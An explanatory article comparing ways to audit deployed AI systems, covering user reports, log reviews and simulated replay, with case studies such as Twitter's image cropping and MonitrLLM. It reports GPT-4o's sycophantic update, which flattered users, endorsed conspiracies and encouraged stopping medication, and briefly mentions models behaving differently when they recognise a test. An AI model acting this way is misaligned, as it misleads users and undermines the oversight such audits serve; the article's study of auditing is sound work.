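# Auditing deployed AI systems: user reviews, log reviews and simulated use compared

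## What an audit of a deployed AI system is, and the three ways to do one

An audit of an AI system systematically checks the system's behavior against a stated expectation. The expectation may come from a law, a company's published rules, a measure of fairness, or the purpose a user had in mind. A deployed system is one that people already use, such as a chatbot, a hiring filter or the software that crops photographs on a social network. There are three ways to audit a deployed system. In an end-user audit, people who use the system or live with its effects judge its outputs. In a post-hoc audit, reviewers examine records of the system's past outputs. In a simulated audit, auditors give the system replayed or invented inputs and judge the new outputs.

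In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI’s Black Box* (2026), the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa traces the idea of auditing AI to studies from the 1960s in which social scientists checked whether employers and lenders were obeying new civil rights laws. An early audit of software concerned SABRE, the booking system that American Airlines developed in 1960 for travel agents. Rival airlines noticed their flights missing from its search results and compiled data on the pattern. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned this "display bias".

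Most definitions of an audit share a core with the one in ISO 9000, the international standard on quality management, which describes a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering evidence and judging how far it meets set criteria (ERA's *Audit*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways). In *Auditing of AI*, Mökander (2024) says the subject of an audit can be a person, an organisation or a technical system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise counts reviews of a company's procedures as audits. User reviews, log reviews and simulated use are all ways of doing a narrower task, which is checking what a system actually does.

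Writers disagree about how independent an auditor must be. Birhane and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, accept an audit from inside the company only if the auditors work separately from the team that built the system and the audit aims at accountability. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, prefers to call a product team's check of its own product an "evaluation" or "assurance". Independence is a reasonable concern here, since much of the experimental evidence on these methods comes from developers studying their own models. But a log review follows the same steps whoever does it, so a comparison of methods can use that evidence as long as the reader knows who produced it.

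### Why tests before release are not enough

Developers now routinely test AI systems before releasing them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, gives two basic reasons to keep checking them after release. Most pre-release tests take place in controlled settings that leave out real-world dynamics, and a model can give different responses to the same input.

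The way people use a system also changes over time. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, list causes that include world events, new applications, new third-party tools and the seasons. They tracked misbehaviour in ChatGPT across several model releases and found that rates often varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI was adjusting the models' standing instructions over the same period, so changes in use cannot explain all of that variation. Even so, a failure rate measured in the week of release may be a poor guide to the rate three months later.

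Users also adapt to the system, and sometimes they try to break it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released in 2016, learned from its exchanges with people on Twitter. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) recount in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* that users used Tay in ways its developers had not foreseen, and in less than 24 hours it was producing racist and misogynistic messages.

Other failures depend on a context the testers do not share. Shen and colleagues describe a product team that spent many months reducing gender and racial bias in an image-captioning system, but learned after release that the system was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches". Twitter said it had tested its image-cropping software for bias before using it, but users found the software centring white faces and cropping out Black ones, because they were posting kinds of pictures the team had not anticipated.

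A small trial with real users before release can still miss problems. In 2025 an update to OpenAI's model GPT-4o made it sycophantic, meaning too quick to agree with and flatter the user. OpenAI wrote afterwards that its offline evaluations had generally looked good and that the few users who tried the model beforehand seemed to like it. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. This is a problem for end-user audits too, because the people judging the model liked the faulty behaviour.

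A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which is known as evaluation awareness. Early tests are still necessary despite these difficulties. Diakopoulos considers them particularly necessary for high-risk or rare scenarios, where it would be reckless to wait for the failure to happen in use.

### The four parts of an audit

Any audit of behaviour needs cases to look at, someone or something to judge them, a standard to judge by, and a way to combine the individual judgements into a finding. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) similarly treat setting the criteria, collecting information, generating findings and reaching conclusions as separate tasks.

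The separation matters because changing one part can reverse the result. COMPAS, a tool used in US criminal justice, estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found it biased against Black defendants, while Northpointe, its developer, replied that it was fair. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that both sides relied on the same underlying data but applied different standards. ProPublica asked how many of the defendants who did not reoffend had been rated high-risk, whereas Northpointe asked how many of the defendants rated high-risk did not reoffend.

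Invented figures show how both could be right. Suppose a tool assesses 100 people in each of two groups:

- In group A, 50 people reoffend. The tool rates 50 people high-risk, and 40 of them reoffend.
- In group B, 20 people reoffend. The tool rates 20 people high-risk, and 16 of them reoffend.

In both groups, 20% of the people rated high-risk did not reoffend, so the tool treats the groups alike by Northpointe's kind of measure. But among people who did not reoffend, the tool rated 10 of 50 (20%) high-risk in group A and 4 of 80 (5%) in group B, a large disparity by ProPublica's kind of measure. The dispute is about which standard should apply, so more data would not settle it.

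The last part, reaching a finding, is the easiest to neglect. One bad answer is only an anecdote, so to make a claim about the system, an auditor has to count failures, sort them into types, or compare one set of cases with another. Vadlamani and colleagues would treat this step entirely as statistics, with the auditor estimating the risk that the system is breaking a stated constraint and reporting the uncertainty in that estimate.

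### The three methods compared

| | End-user audit | Post-hoc audit | Simulated audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of the cases** | Users' own tasks, or inputs they try in a session they lead | Records of past interactions or decisions | Openings of real conversations, or invented inputs, to which a model gives new responses |
| **Judge** | People who use the system or feel its effects | Human reviewers or an AI reviewer (a language model that labels outputs as failures or not) | Human reviewers, an AI reviewer, or a comparison with a known answer |
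| **Standard** | The user's own goal or sense of harm | A written policy, a law or a fairness measure | A written policy, or a correct answer fixed in advance |
| **Step to a finding** | Grouping reports into types of failure and looking for patterns | Counting failures, clustering them, or comparing groups of users | Calculating a failure rate on the test cases, which carries over to real use only if the cases resemble it |

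The entries describe the usual arrangement, and real audits vary. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) ran an end-user audit during ordinary work. They asked 26 college students to use ChatGPT as they normally would for two weeks and to report conversations worth reflecting on, good or bad. Each report linked the conversation to the student's purpose, a note on how it went and a rating from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a conversation as a failure only when the note or rating indicated that the student's goal had not been met, never on the basis of the transcript alone. Two of the researchers then sorted the failures into six types, such as factual error, refusal, or answering a different question from the one asked.

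For a post-hoc audit, Sheahan (2026, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*) had AI reviewers read past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed it. The reviewers looked for conversations in which the user's mood worsened and considered whether the assistant had done something wrong to cause it. They also grouped the failures by common theme, and Sheahan related the results to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

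Williams and colleagues ran a simulated audit by replay. They took real conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a chosen model write the next response. AI reviewers checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the share flagged to estimate the rate in real use. They designed the procedure to forecast an unreleased model's behaviour, but it can also be applied to a released model, and they also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4.

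### Borderline forms

Some audits seem to fit two columns. An audit is an end-user audit if the users or the people affected judge the outputs, whether or not those outputs existed before it began. If someone else judges them, the audit is post-hoc if the outputs already existed and simulated if they are new.

Under this rule, a session with a special tool is an end-user audit, even though it interrupts ordinary work and participants may type inputs they would never otherwise need. This matches the usage in *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the term for large-scale audits led by non-technical users. It is broader than the "everyday algorithm auditing" of Shen and colleagues, which covers only what people notice through day-to-day use. The workflow in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) is a borderline case because AI agents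 propose inputs to try, point out candidate failures and draft the report. A human auditor still explores the system, reflects on the outputs and reports the findings, so the session counts as user-led. If the human only watched and the agents' verdicts stood, it would be a simulated audit.

Replay is the form most likely to be misclassified, because it starts from a log. The log supplies only the opening of the conversation. The response under review is new, so no user ever received it and nobody can know how the user would have reacted. Replay therefore counts as simulated. Sheahan's method is also a borderline case, but it counts as post-hoc because AI reviewers made the judgements afterwards, even though users' reactions guided the search.

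Older forms of audit, except code audits, also fit this scheme. Shen and colleagues summarise a taxonomy by Christian Sandvig and others that includes "sock puppet" audits, in which researchers create fake accounts, and crowdsourced audits, in which they hire people to carry out assigned tests. Both are simulated, since even the hired testers work through cases the researchers give them. In a code audit, experts read the program itself and examine no outputs. This requires access that outsiders rarely have.

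### Four terms of measurement

Prevalence is the share of interactions in which a given failure occurs. If an assistant invents a source in 300 of 10,000 conversations, the prevalence is 3%. Prevalence must be measured over all interactions or a fair sample of them. Ojewale and colleagues found that 23.1% of the conversations in their study failed, but the students had chosen which ones to report, so this figure does not measure the prevalence of failure across all their use of ChatGPT.

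Sensitivity is the share of real failures that a reviewer or method catches. A reviewer who reads 50 faulty answers and flags 40 has a sensitivity of 80%.

The false-positive rate is the share of sound outputs that a reviewer wrongly flags. If the same reviewer reads 1,000 sound answers and flags 20, the rate is 2%. A reviewer can always raise sensitivity by flagging more, but this usually produces more false positives, so one figure means little without the other. Williams and colleagues report comparable figures for a detector that looked for tests instead of failures. It correctly labelled 98.9% to 100% of conventional test runs as tests, but also gave that label to 5.38% of real conversations. In many of those conversations, users were informally trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

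Coverage is the range of situations and types of failure that an audit can observe. An audit that excludes conversations with attached files cannot find an assistant misreading an attached spreadsheet, however good its reviewers are. Williams and colleagues had to exclude these conversations for technical reasons, and they also left out business customers' traffic. Low coverage and low sensitivity both lead to missed failures, but auditors need to examine different cases to widen coverage and use a better judge to raise sensitivity.

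### A running example

Suppose a general-purpose assistant handles 1,000,000 conversations a month and has three faults.

The common fault is that the system ignores a limit the user has set, for instance by writing 600 words when the user asked for 200. This happens in 20,000 conversations a month, or 2% of the total, and any affected user can see it at once.

The rare fault destroys data. A user asks for a small program to tidy a spreadsheet, and the assistant writes one that deletes far more than the user intended. Sheahan describes a real case of this kind, in which the user reported losing all of their data. In the example, the fault occurs in 10 conversations a month, or one in 100,000. Users notice the loss, but only after running the program.

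The group difference is in how often the assistant wrongly answers questions about entitlement to public benefits. It receives 20,000 of these questions a month from each of two regions, and gets 5% wrong for the first region (1,000 answers) and 10% wrong for the second (2,000). The wrong answers look as plausible as the right ones. Even a user in the second region who catches a mistake sees only that one, and cannot tell that people in the first region get half as many.

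Real gaps of this kind can be much wider. Metaxa's group asked chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude thousands of questions about abortion law and checked the answers against the law of each US state. Metaxa told Penn Engineering that accuracy averaged about 78%, but ranged from 44% in North Dakota to 99% in Vermont and was lower in states with more restrictive laws. A user asking in North Dakota would have seen only the answer for that state.

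## Users who notice failures during ordinary work, and what becomes of their reports

An end-user audit can begin unplanned, when someone using a system for their own purposes sees an output that looks wrong, wonders whether it is part of a pattern, tries a few more inputs and tells other people. Shen and colleagues call this everyday algorithm auditing. They gathered 15 cases from news and social media, in systems ranging from image search to credit cards, and divided the process into four phases: initiation, raising awareness, forming and testing hypotheses, and remediation, in which the operator changes something. Many cases skip a phase or stop before the last one. If an organisation collects the complaints through a form, there is also an aggregation step, in which somebody turns the reports into a claim about the system.

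### How the Twitter cropping audit unfolded

Twitter designed its cropping algorithm to show, in a tweet's preview, the part of a large picture that people were most likely to look at. In September 2020 Colin Madland, a PhD student, was tweeting that Zoom seemed not to recognise a Black colleague's face. He posted a screenshot of the two of them side by side, and Twitter's preview showed only Madland, who has lighter skin. Shen and colleagues suggest that thinking about one racial bias may have made him more likely to notice another.

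Madland flipped the picture so the two men changed sides, but the preview still showed Madland. Another user then put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Somebody suggested that the algorithm might favour red, the colour of McConnell's tie, so a user swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Later tests varied the background, contrast and number of people, and some used cartoon characters or dogs.

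Swapping one feature and holding the rest fixed is sound experimental practice. But people who tried the test and got an unremarkable crop had less reason to post it, so nobody could work out from the tweets how often the algorithm favoured lighter skin. Researchers later measured the disparity systematically, and Twitter removed the algorithm in May 2021.

In January 2019 a user had already complained that the same algorithm had cropped the heads off both women in a picture of two women and two men, but kept the men's heads. Hardly anyone joined in and nothing changed. The users who started the two audits had comparably large followings, so that does not explain the difference. Shen and colleagues suggest possible reasons, such as the prominence of the Black Lives Matter movement in 2020, but leave the question open. Anyone relying on public complaints would have found plenty of evidence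 of racial bias in the algorithm but almost none of gender bias.

### Where people look for problems

DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, watched people deliberately search for harmful bias. They recruited 23 people, giving priority to marginalised groups, and asked each to explore Google Images for about an hour while thinking aloud. Twenty-two of them then reported problems in a diary over 14 days, and some joined workshops to assess one another's reports.

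The diaries produced 160 reports. Participants came across 74 of the reported problems during everyday use, or a little over three each in two weeks, and found the other 86 by searching. The researchers paid $5 a report, up to $30, and had just spent an hour discussing bias with each participant, so people would presumably report far less without the payment and discussion.

Most participants drew on their own experience when searching. One who described herself as plus-size noticed the lack of larger bodies in the results for "group of people", and a computer science student looked up computer scientists, expecting to see mostly men. This use of personal experience is the main strength of user reports, because a development team may lack the experience needed to notice a problem. It also limits coverage, since people are unlikely to search for a bias they have never encountered elsewhere.

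Participants often disagreed about what they saw. After searching for "beautiful woman", one concluded that all races were represented, while others noticed a lack of different skin tones. Seven participants believed that search results should mirror reality, and treated the results as evidence of what reality is like. One saw many women and few men and guessed that the field was mostly female. A user who reasons this way cannot catch a skewed result, because they are using the result itself to judge what is accurate.

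A system's layout also affects how easily users notice failures. Google Images shows results in a grid, which makes a skew easy to see. One participant remarked that the weddings all looked Western, but only after spotting one that did not. A chatbot usually gives one answer at a time, so its users have no grid of results to compare, although tools for user-led audits such as IndieLabel and WeAudit can offer a wider view.

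Many of the diary reports would have needed more work before anyone could act on them. Only 77 of the 160 both connected the problem to an algorithm and described it as harmful. In one workshop, a participant wondered whether some pictures of earrings on white women had come from a single shop's advertisement rather than a search. Another group wanted to know the reporter's age, gender and search history before blaming YouTube's recommendations. A reviewer may be unable to recover such details later, although the reporter could easily have supplied them at the time.

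### Who does the work

Public audits involve many more people than a workshop, and most of them do very little. Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, collected 17,984 tweets from four cases:

- Twitter's image cropping.
- ImageNet Roulette, an art project that labelled faces in uploaded photographs to expose bias in a well-known set of training images.
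- Portrait AI, an app that redrew photographs as European paintings and often turned people of colour white.
- Apple Card, a credit card that, according to its users, gave men much higher limits than their wives.

The researchers sorted the tweets into five roles. Hypothesising tweets proposed explanations or tests, and evidence tweets shared results. Amplification tweets spread news of the case or drew in other people, contextualisation tweets connected it to a wider debate, and escalation tweets were mainly emotional reactions.

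| Case | Tweets | Participants | Share who tweeted more than once | Most common role | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter cropping | 11,323 | 10,160 | 5.87% | Escalation (69.21%) | Twitter removed the algorithm |
| ImageNet Roulette | 2,813 | 2,286 | 13.69% | Evidence (52.44%) | About 600,000 images removed from ImageNet |
| Portrait AI | 1,440 | 1,226 | 10.28% | Evidence (72.5%) | An apology in the app's description, but no fix |
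| Apple Card | 2,408 | 1,687 | 12.66% | Amplification (85.05%) | A New York regulator investigated and found no illegal discrimination |

Li and colleagues labelled 1,800 tweets by hand and trained a program to label the rest, with 88% accuracy. That is accurate enough to trust the large differences between cases, but not the figures for the smallest categories, such as the 0.14% of ImageNet Roulette tweets that the program labelled as hypothesising.

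Portrait AI, the case with the largest share of evidence, got the weakest response. Many of its users were only sharing their portraits, so the share overstates how much auditing they did. Still, Li and colleagues conclude that amplification and escalation seem especially important for getting an operator or a regulator to respond. This is a weakness of public complaint as an auditing method, because the attention a complaint gets is a poor guide to whether it is correct. Shen and colleagues describe Booking.com users who found that a hotel with the lowest mark on every question still scored 2.5 out of 10. They were right but got little publicity, though the company eventually changed its scale. Business owners' accusations that Yelp hid good reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising led to hundreds of lawsuits and wide press coverage, but the owners never proved the bias.

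### MonitrLLM: replacing the public thread with a form

Researchers can collect reports without relying on publicity. In MonitrLLM, Ojewale and colleagues collected students' reports through a browser extension that opens a five-field form beside ChatGPT. Students pasted in a link to the conversation, and the system used it to fetch the full transcript and store it with their answers. Students could view or delete their reports at any time.

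The researchers recruited 26 students at one university in the northeastern United States, offered a raffle for six $50 gift cards, and encouraged each student to report at least one conversation a day. The students submitted 206 reports. Twelve had links that no longer worked, which left 194 conversations from 25 students.

The students' average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, but their notes and ratings showed that 45 of the 194 conversations (23.1%) had failed to meet their goal. Only 12 conversations (6.2%) received a 1 or a 2, so a company that watched only for bad ratings would have missed at least 33 of the 45 failures. In one conversation, a student sent 16 follow-up messages and gave a rating of 4, but wrote that the answers were inaccurate about 10% of the time. Nothing in the transcript marked it as a failure, so a method that looks for users' reactions in logs would probably have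 missed it.

Conversations with at least one follow-up message failed 30.0% of the time, compared with 12.0% for those that ended after one exchange. Failed conversations averaged 6.11 user messages, compared with 3.12 for successful ones. Ojewale and colleagues reasonably treat a long conversation as a sign of difficulty, but length need not cause failure, since a user who gets a bad first answer has to ask again. The type of task also plays a part. 80% of coding conversations had follow-ups, and coding had one of the highest failure rates, at 32.0%.

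The most common failure was answering a different question from the one the student meant (15 conversations). In 11 more, the student was dissatisfied but neither the note nor the transcript explained why. Ten became repetitive without reaching a usable result, seven contained factual errors, one involved a refusal or a limit on what the model could do, and one lacked adequate sources.

These figures come from a small pilot of 194 conversations. Even with a random sample of that size, the failure rate could be anywhere between roughly 18% and 30%, and this sample was not random, because students chose what to report and the researchers had told them to leave out private conversations. Reports from the same student are also not independent, since a student who writes vague requests may get poor answers every time. The pilot is much better evidence that ratings hide failures than of how often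 ChatGPT fails.

### Failures that users do not catch

Users can report only the errors they recognise. The seven conversations with factual errors had an average rating of 3.57, well above the 2.60 for conversations that went round in circles. Ojewale and colleagues think this is probably because students detected only some of the errors, and regard seven as a lower bound. One student noticed that ChatGPT had taken section numbers from an older edition of a text, but a student without the newer edition to hand would have had no reason to report this.

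In medicine, checking is part of the job. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech-recognition errors are relatively easy to spot because the typical one is a wrong word on the page. The review warns that omissions may be especially hard to find, since the reader has to notice that something is missing. Checking also takes time. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note.

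Users may also trust a system too much to check it. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) summarises a 2023 experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote "significantly less secure code" and often rated their insecure solutions as secure. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites similar findings, including that developers skip critical review of generated code. It also cites Schreiber and Tippe's analysis of 7,703 files attributed to AI tools, which people had accepted and published in public code repositories. Of these, 12.1% had at least one detectable security weakness, and the rates were highest for Python.

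None of these figures measures the share of a chatbot's errors that its users notice. Together they suggest that the share is high for faults that get in the user's way and low for plausible mistakes in subjects the user does not know well. Coding assistants have improved a great deal since 2023, so there are fewer errors to catch, but users who rarely encounter errors have less reason to look for them.

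Some failures harm a person who never sees the output. When a hiring filter wrongly rejects an applicant, the recruiter sees only the shortlist, and the applicant learns only that they were rejected. If an AI tool that writes up medical appointments leaves out a symptom, the harm falls on the patient rather than the clinician who uses the tool. Unequal treatment is hard to notice even for the people it affects. The Apple Card complaints began when the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson found that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He could see the gap because the two of them compared limits, which most users never do.

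### Tools that help users check

A co-audit tool helps a person check an AI output while they are still working with it. *Securing AI-Generated Code* proposes one for programmers, a "just-in-time" pipeline that detects and repairs vulnerabilities in generated code. Checking aids can also be much simpler. For the three faults in the running example, they might work as follows:

- For the ignored length limit, a word counter is enough, and most users would notice the fault without one.
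- For the program that deletes spreadsheet data, the tool could run the program on a copy and list the rows it would remove before the user applies it to the real file.
- For the wrong answers about benefits, the tool could show the official rule beside each claim. The user would still have to read the rule and understand how it applies.

The tool helps most with the second fault, because it warns users about a loss they would otherwise discover too late. It helps less with the third. A student in the MonitrLLM pilot asked for 25 reputable sources and found only four useful, and would still have had to read them even with a link beside each one. A tool that misses errors could also do harm by giving users a reason to stop checking. A tool that checks only one person's answer cannot show that people in another region get better ones.

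Co-audit tools can still make reports more useful. If a user flags the spreadsheet program from within the checking tool, the report can include the list of rows, so whoever receives it does not have to reconstruct what went wrong.

### Why a count of reports is not a prevalence

The number of reports that an operator should expect depends on four things:

**expected reports = uses × failure rate × share noticed × share of those reported**

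Prevalence is only the second term in the formula. The table below applies the formula to the running example of an assistant that handles 1,000,000 conversations a month. The shares noticed and reported are invented, but they follow the pattern described above, in which users notice some faults far more easily than others and are more likely to report serious ones.

| Fault | Failures a month | Share noticed | Share of those reported | Expected reports |
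|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored length limit | 20,000 | 90% | 0.5% | 90 |
| Wrong benefits answer | 3,000 | 2% | 10% | 6 |
| Deleted data | 10 | 80% | 50% | 4 |

Wrong benefits answers are 300 times as common as deleted data, but they produce only one and a half times as many reports. An operator who ranked faults by number of complaints would see two minor issues of similar size.

An operator cannot estimate the failure rate from the number of reports without knowing the last two terms. Ninety reports about length fit a failure rate of 2% if users report 0.5% of the failures they notice, but also a rate of 0.1% if they report 10%. Changes in the number of reports over time are just as ambiguous, because a news story about a fault can double the reports in a week when the system has not changed.

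The formula also leaves out mistaken reports. Suppose users wrongly complain about length in one of every 10,000 conversations in which the assistant respected the limit or was given none. There are 980,000 such conversations, so they yield 98 mistaken complaints, more than the 90 correct ones. Reviewers can remove many of the mistaken complaints by reading the transcripts, which is a good reason to attach transcripts to reports.

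Ojewale and colleagues propose adding a mode that collects a random fraction of users' conversations alongside the voluntary reports. The random sample would give an estimate of the failure rate, and comparing the two would show how much voluntary reporting distorts that rate. A random sample of ordinary size would almost certainly contain no cases of a fault as rare as the deleted data, which occurs in one conversation in 100,000, but voluntary reports would still include about four cases a month.

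### Aggregated individual reporting

A report can be valuable even if the number of reports is a poor measure of how often a system fails. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a standing scheme for collecting such reports. People affected by one specific AI system submit reports, which are continually analysed together, and the scheme's administrator acts if the analysis shows a problem. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the product (such as a hospital) or an outside body. A developer can fix the AI system directly but may ignore unwelcome findings. An outside body has little information beyond the reports and has to rely on publicity or legal pressure.

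The proposal borrows from older reporting systems in aviation and medicine, such as the US Aviation Safety Reporting System and the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). These systems are valuable because they reveal patterns across reports. One patient's illness after a vaccination may be a coincidence, so VAERS analysts look for adverse events that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, then investigate further. Aviation safety specialists also use reports to improve procedures, which does more good than correcting each incident separately.

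Dai, Raji and colleagues contrast this with the complaint database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned and requires a reply, but the researchers knew of no enforcement or legislation that had followed from analysis of the complaints as a whole, even though academics have found troubling trends in them. Most AI incident databases collect news stories about any AI system, so they reveal little about how one system treats its ordinary users.

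Aviation and vaccine reporting systems are useful but imperfect comparisons. Aviation reports come from practitioners who know what normal operation looks like, and VAERS combines voluntary reports from patients with mandatory ones from manufacturers and health professionals. Most people who report chatbot failures are laypeople, and no professionals report the failures they miss.

### Testing whether one group is over-represented

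Reports can sometimes reveal unequal treatment that no single user could see. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for this, which compares a group's share of the reports with its share of all users. If a group makes up 20% of users but files 35% of the reports, it is over-represented by a factor of 1.75.

That factor does not directly show how much more often the system fails the group, because the group may simply be readier to complain. The calculation has three steps:

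1. By Bayes' rule, the factor of over-representation equals the group's reporting rate divided by the average reporting rate.
2. A reporting rate is the failure rate multiplied by the number of reports per failure.
3. So the group's failure rate, relative to the average, equals the factor of over-representation divided by the group's relative readiness to report.

If the group's over-representation in the reports is at least β and the group files at most *b* times the average number of reports per failure, then its relative failure rate is at least β/*b*. With β = 1.75 and *b* = 1.25, the system fails the group at least 1.4 times as often as it fails users on average. This conclusion depends on the assumed value of *b*, which has to come from outside the reports.

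Reports arrive one at a time, and an analyst who runs an ordinary statistical test after each one will eventually get a false alarm. Dai, Gradu and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which have a higher threshold to account for repeated testing, and they raise it further to account for the number of groups tested.

They tried the method on historical VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They compared 29 groups defined by age and sex, and at the least strict setting assumed that no group filed mistaken reports at more than twice the population's overall reporting rate. Every version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports. The alarm would have come between 22 February and 20 April 2021, depending on the version and the threshold. This is an impressive result for so few reports, but the test identified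 who was at risk only after doctors' case studies had raised the concern, so the researchers already knew to examine myocarditis.

The difference in error rates is harder to detect in the running example, where users in the two regions ask equal numbers of questions about benefits but those in the second get 2,000 of the 3,000 wrong answers. If users everywhere are equally likely to notice and report an error, those in the second region will file about two-thirds of the reports. Using the simpler of the two tests, with the same 10% limit on false alarms as in the vaccine study and no allowance for differences in reporting, it would take about 140 reports to detect this, or nearly two years at six reports a month. If users in the second region were half as likely to report an error as those in the first, each region would produce the same number of reports and the gap would never appear in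 them.

The test also requires the analyst to know each group's share of use. A chatbot's operator may be able to estimate how many benefits questions come from each region, but an outside organisation usually cannot. Both would need reporters to state which group they belong to.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

User feedback helped both to cause and to expose the sycophancy in an update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night to limit the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

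The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably made the shift worse. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

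Neither the favourable offline evaluations nor the small trial with users included a test that specifically tracked sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they had not been asked to look for sycophancy. The company chose the favourable numbers over those impressions and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let qualitative concerns block a release even when the numbers look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, an opt-in trial for users who want to give direct feedback.

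Users noticed many problems that the tests had missed. Dai, Raji and colleagues describe posts in which ChatGPT endorsed a flat Earth and other conspiracy beliefs, encouraged people to stop taking their medication and performed worse on quantitative tasks. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, complained that the model called users brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. Other people invented absurd prompts to see how far the flattery would go. OpenAI says it was monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. Dai, Raji and colleagues give more credit to the public complaints, and argue that likes and reposts on Twitter crudely aggregated them by showing that many people had the same problem.

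Users judged the model in both the small trial and the public release, but their judgements pointed in opposite directions. The trial recorded whether people liked the model, through ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. After release, people could describe what was wrong and compare examples. They could also recognise that everyone was getting the praise they had received, and a flattering answer is much less pleasant when thousands of strangers post the same one.

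It also helped that sycophancy was widespread and made for entertaining screenshots. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives and partners with severe "spiritual delusions" that ChatGPT appeared to have encouraged. Many of these cases had been going on for weeks, so the April update could not fully explain them. National magazines covered the stories, but when Dai, Raji and colleagues wrote in June 2025, OpenAI had published no post that explicitly addressed them. The problem was probably harder to fix than one a rollback could reverse. Dai, Raji and colleagues also suspect that individual stories on Reddit, however alarming, were less likely to convince people that the system itself was at fault than the many near-identical complaints on Twitter.

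## Audits that users lead with special tools

A user who spots one bad output usually cannot tell whether it is part of a pattern. Finding out requires checking many more outputs, which an unorganised crowd does unevenly, as the public tests of Twitter's cropping algorithm showed. Researchers have therefore built tools that do some of the searching and counting but leave the judging to users.

### From 20 ratings to a whole dataset

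Lam and colleagues built IndieLabel to test the idea of an end-user audit. It examines Perspective API, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores online comments for toxicity. Publishers such as *The New York Times* and *El País* have used the scores in various ways, from flagging comments for human review to rejecting them automatically. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), an article from the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes how a session works:

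1. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The comments cover the full range of toxicity, with extra ones near the line between toxic and non-toxic.
2. In about 30 seconds, the tool trains a model that predicts how this user would rate every other comment in a much larger dataset.
3. The user picks a topic from a menu or defines one with a list of words. A chart then shows where Perspective API's scores for comments on that topic differ from the user's predicted ratings.
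4. The user reads some of these comments, selects the ones worth reporting and adds notes on why each is or is not toxic.
5. The user sends the resulting report to the developer. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

The prediction in the second step uses collaborative filtering, a technique best known from film recommendations. Perspective API's training data includes each annotator's ratings. If annotators who rated the 20 comments much as the user did found another comment toxic, the model predicts that the user would too.

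With IndieLabel, the user's opinion is the standard for judging the classifier. Researchers have often used the classifier as the standard instead. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) found 241 papers that use or criticise the classifier. Researchers evaluated it in 83 of them, but in most of the others they relied on its scores to measure the toxicity of something else. Even the evaluations often prove little, because the test labels usually come from the same annotation scheme as the training data. A classifier can match those labels even if the scheme poorly reflects what people find harmful.

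Lam and colleagues had 17 people without technical training try the tool. The participants found problems that experts had already documented, which shows that the method can find problems known to be real. They also raised less familiar ones, such as Perspective API missing veiled forms of hate and wrongly flagging slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. These newer findings cannot be checked against the expert audits in the same way.

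### Why predicted opinions are weak evidence

An IndieLabel user reads a few dozen comments and makes a claim about thousands. Most of the evidence for that claim is a model's predictions of the user's opinions on comments they haven't read, and even a fairly accurate model can distort the total.

Suppose 1,000 comments mention a topic, and the user would disagree with the classifier about 100 of them. Suppose also that the model wrongly predicts the user's verdict (toxic or not) 10% of the time. It will correctly show 90 of the 100 real disagreements, but it will also show 90 false ones among the 900 comments where the user agrees with the classifier. The chart then shows 180 disagreements, half of them false, which is 18% of the comments when the true figure is 10%.

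The examples in the finished report are more trustworthy than the total, because the user has read them and can leave out any that the model got wrong. The user could check the total by rating a random sample of 50 or 100 comments on the topic by hand.

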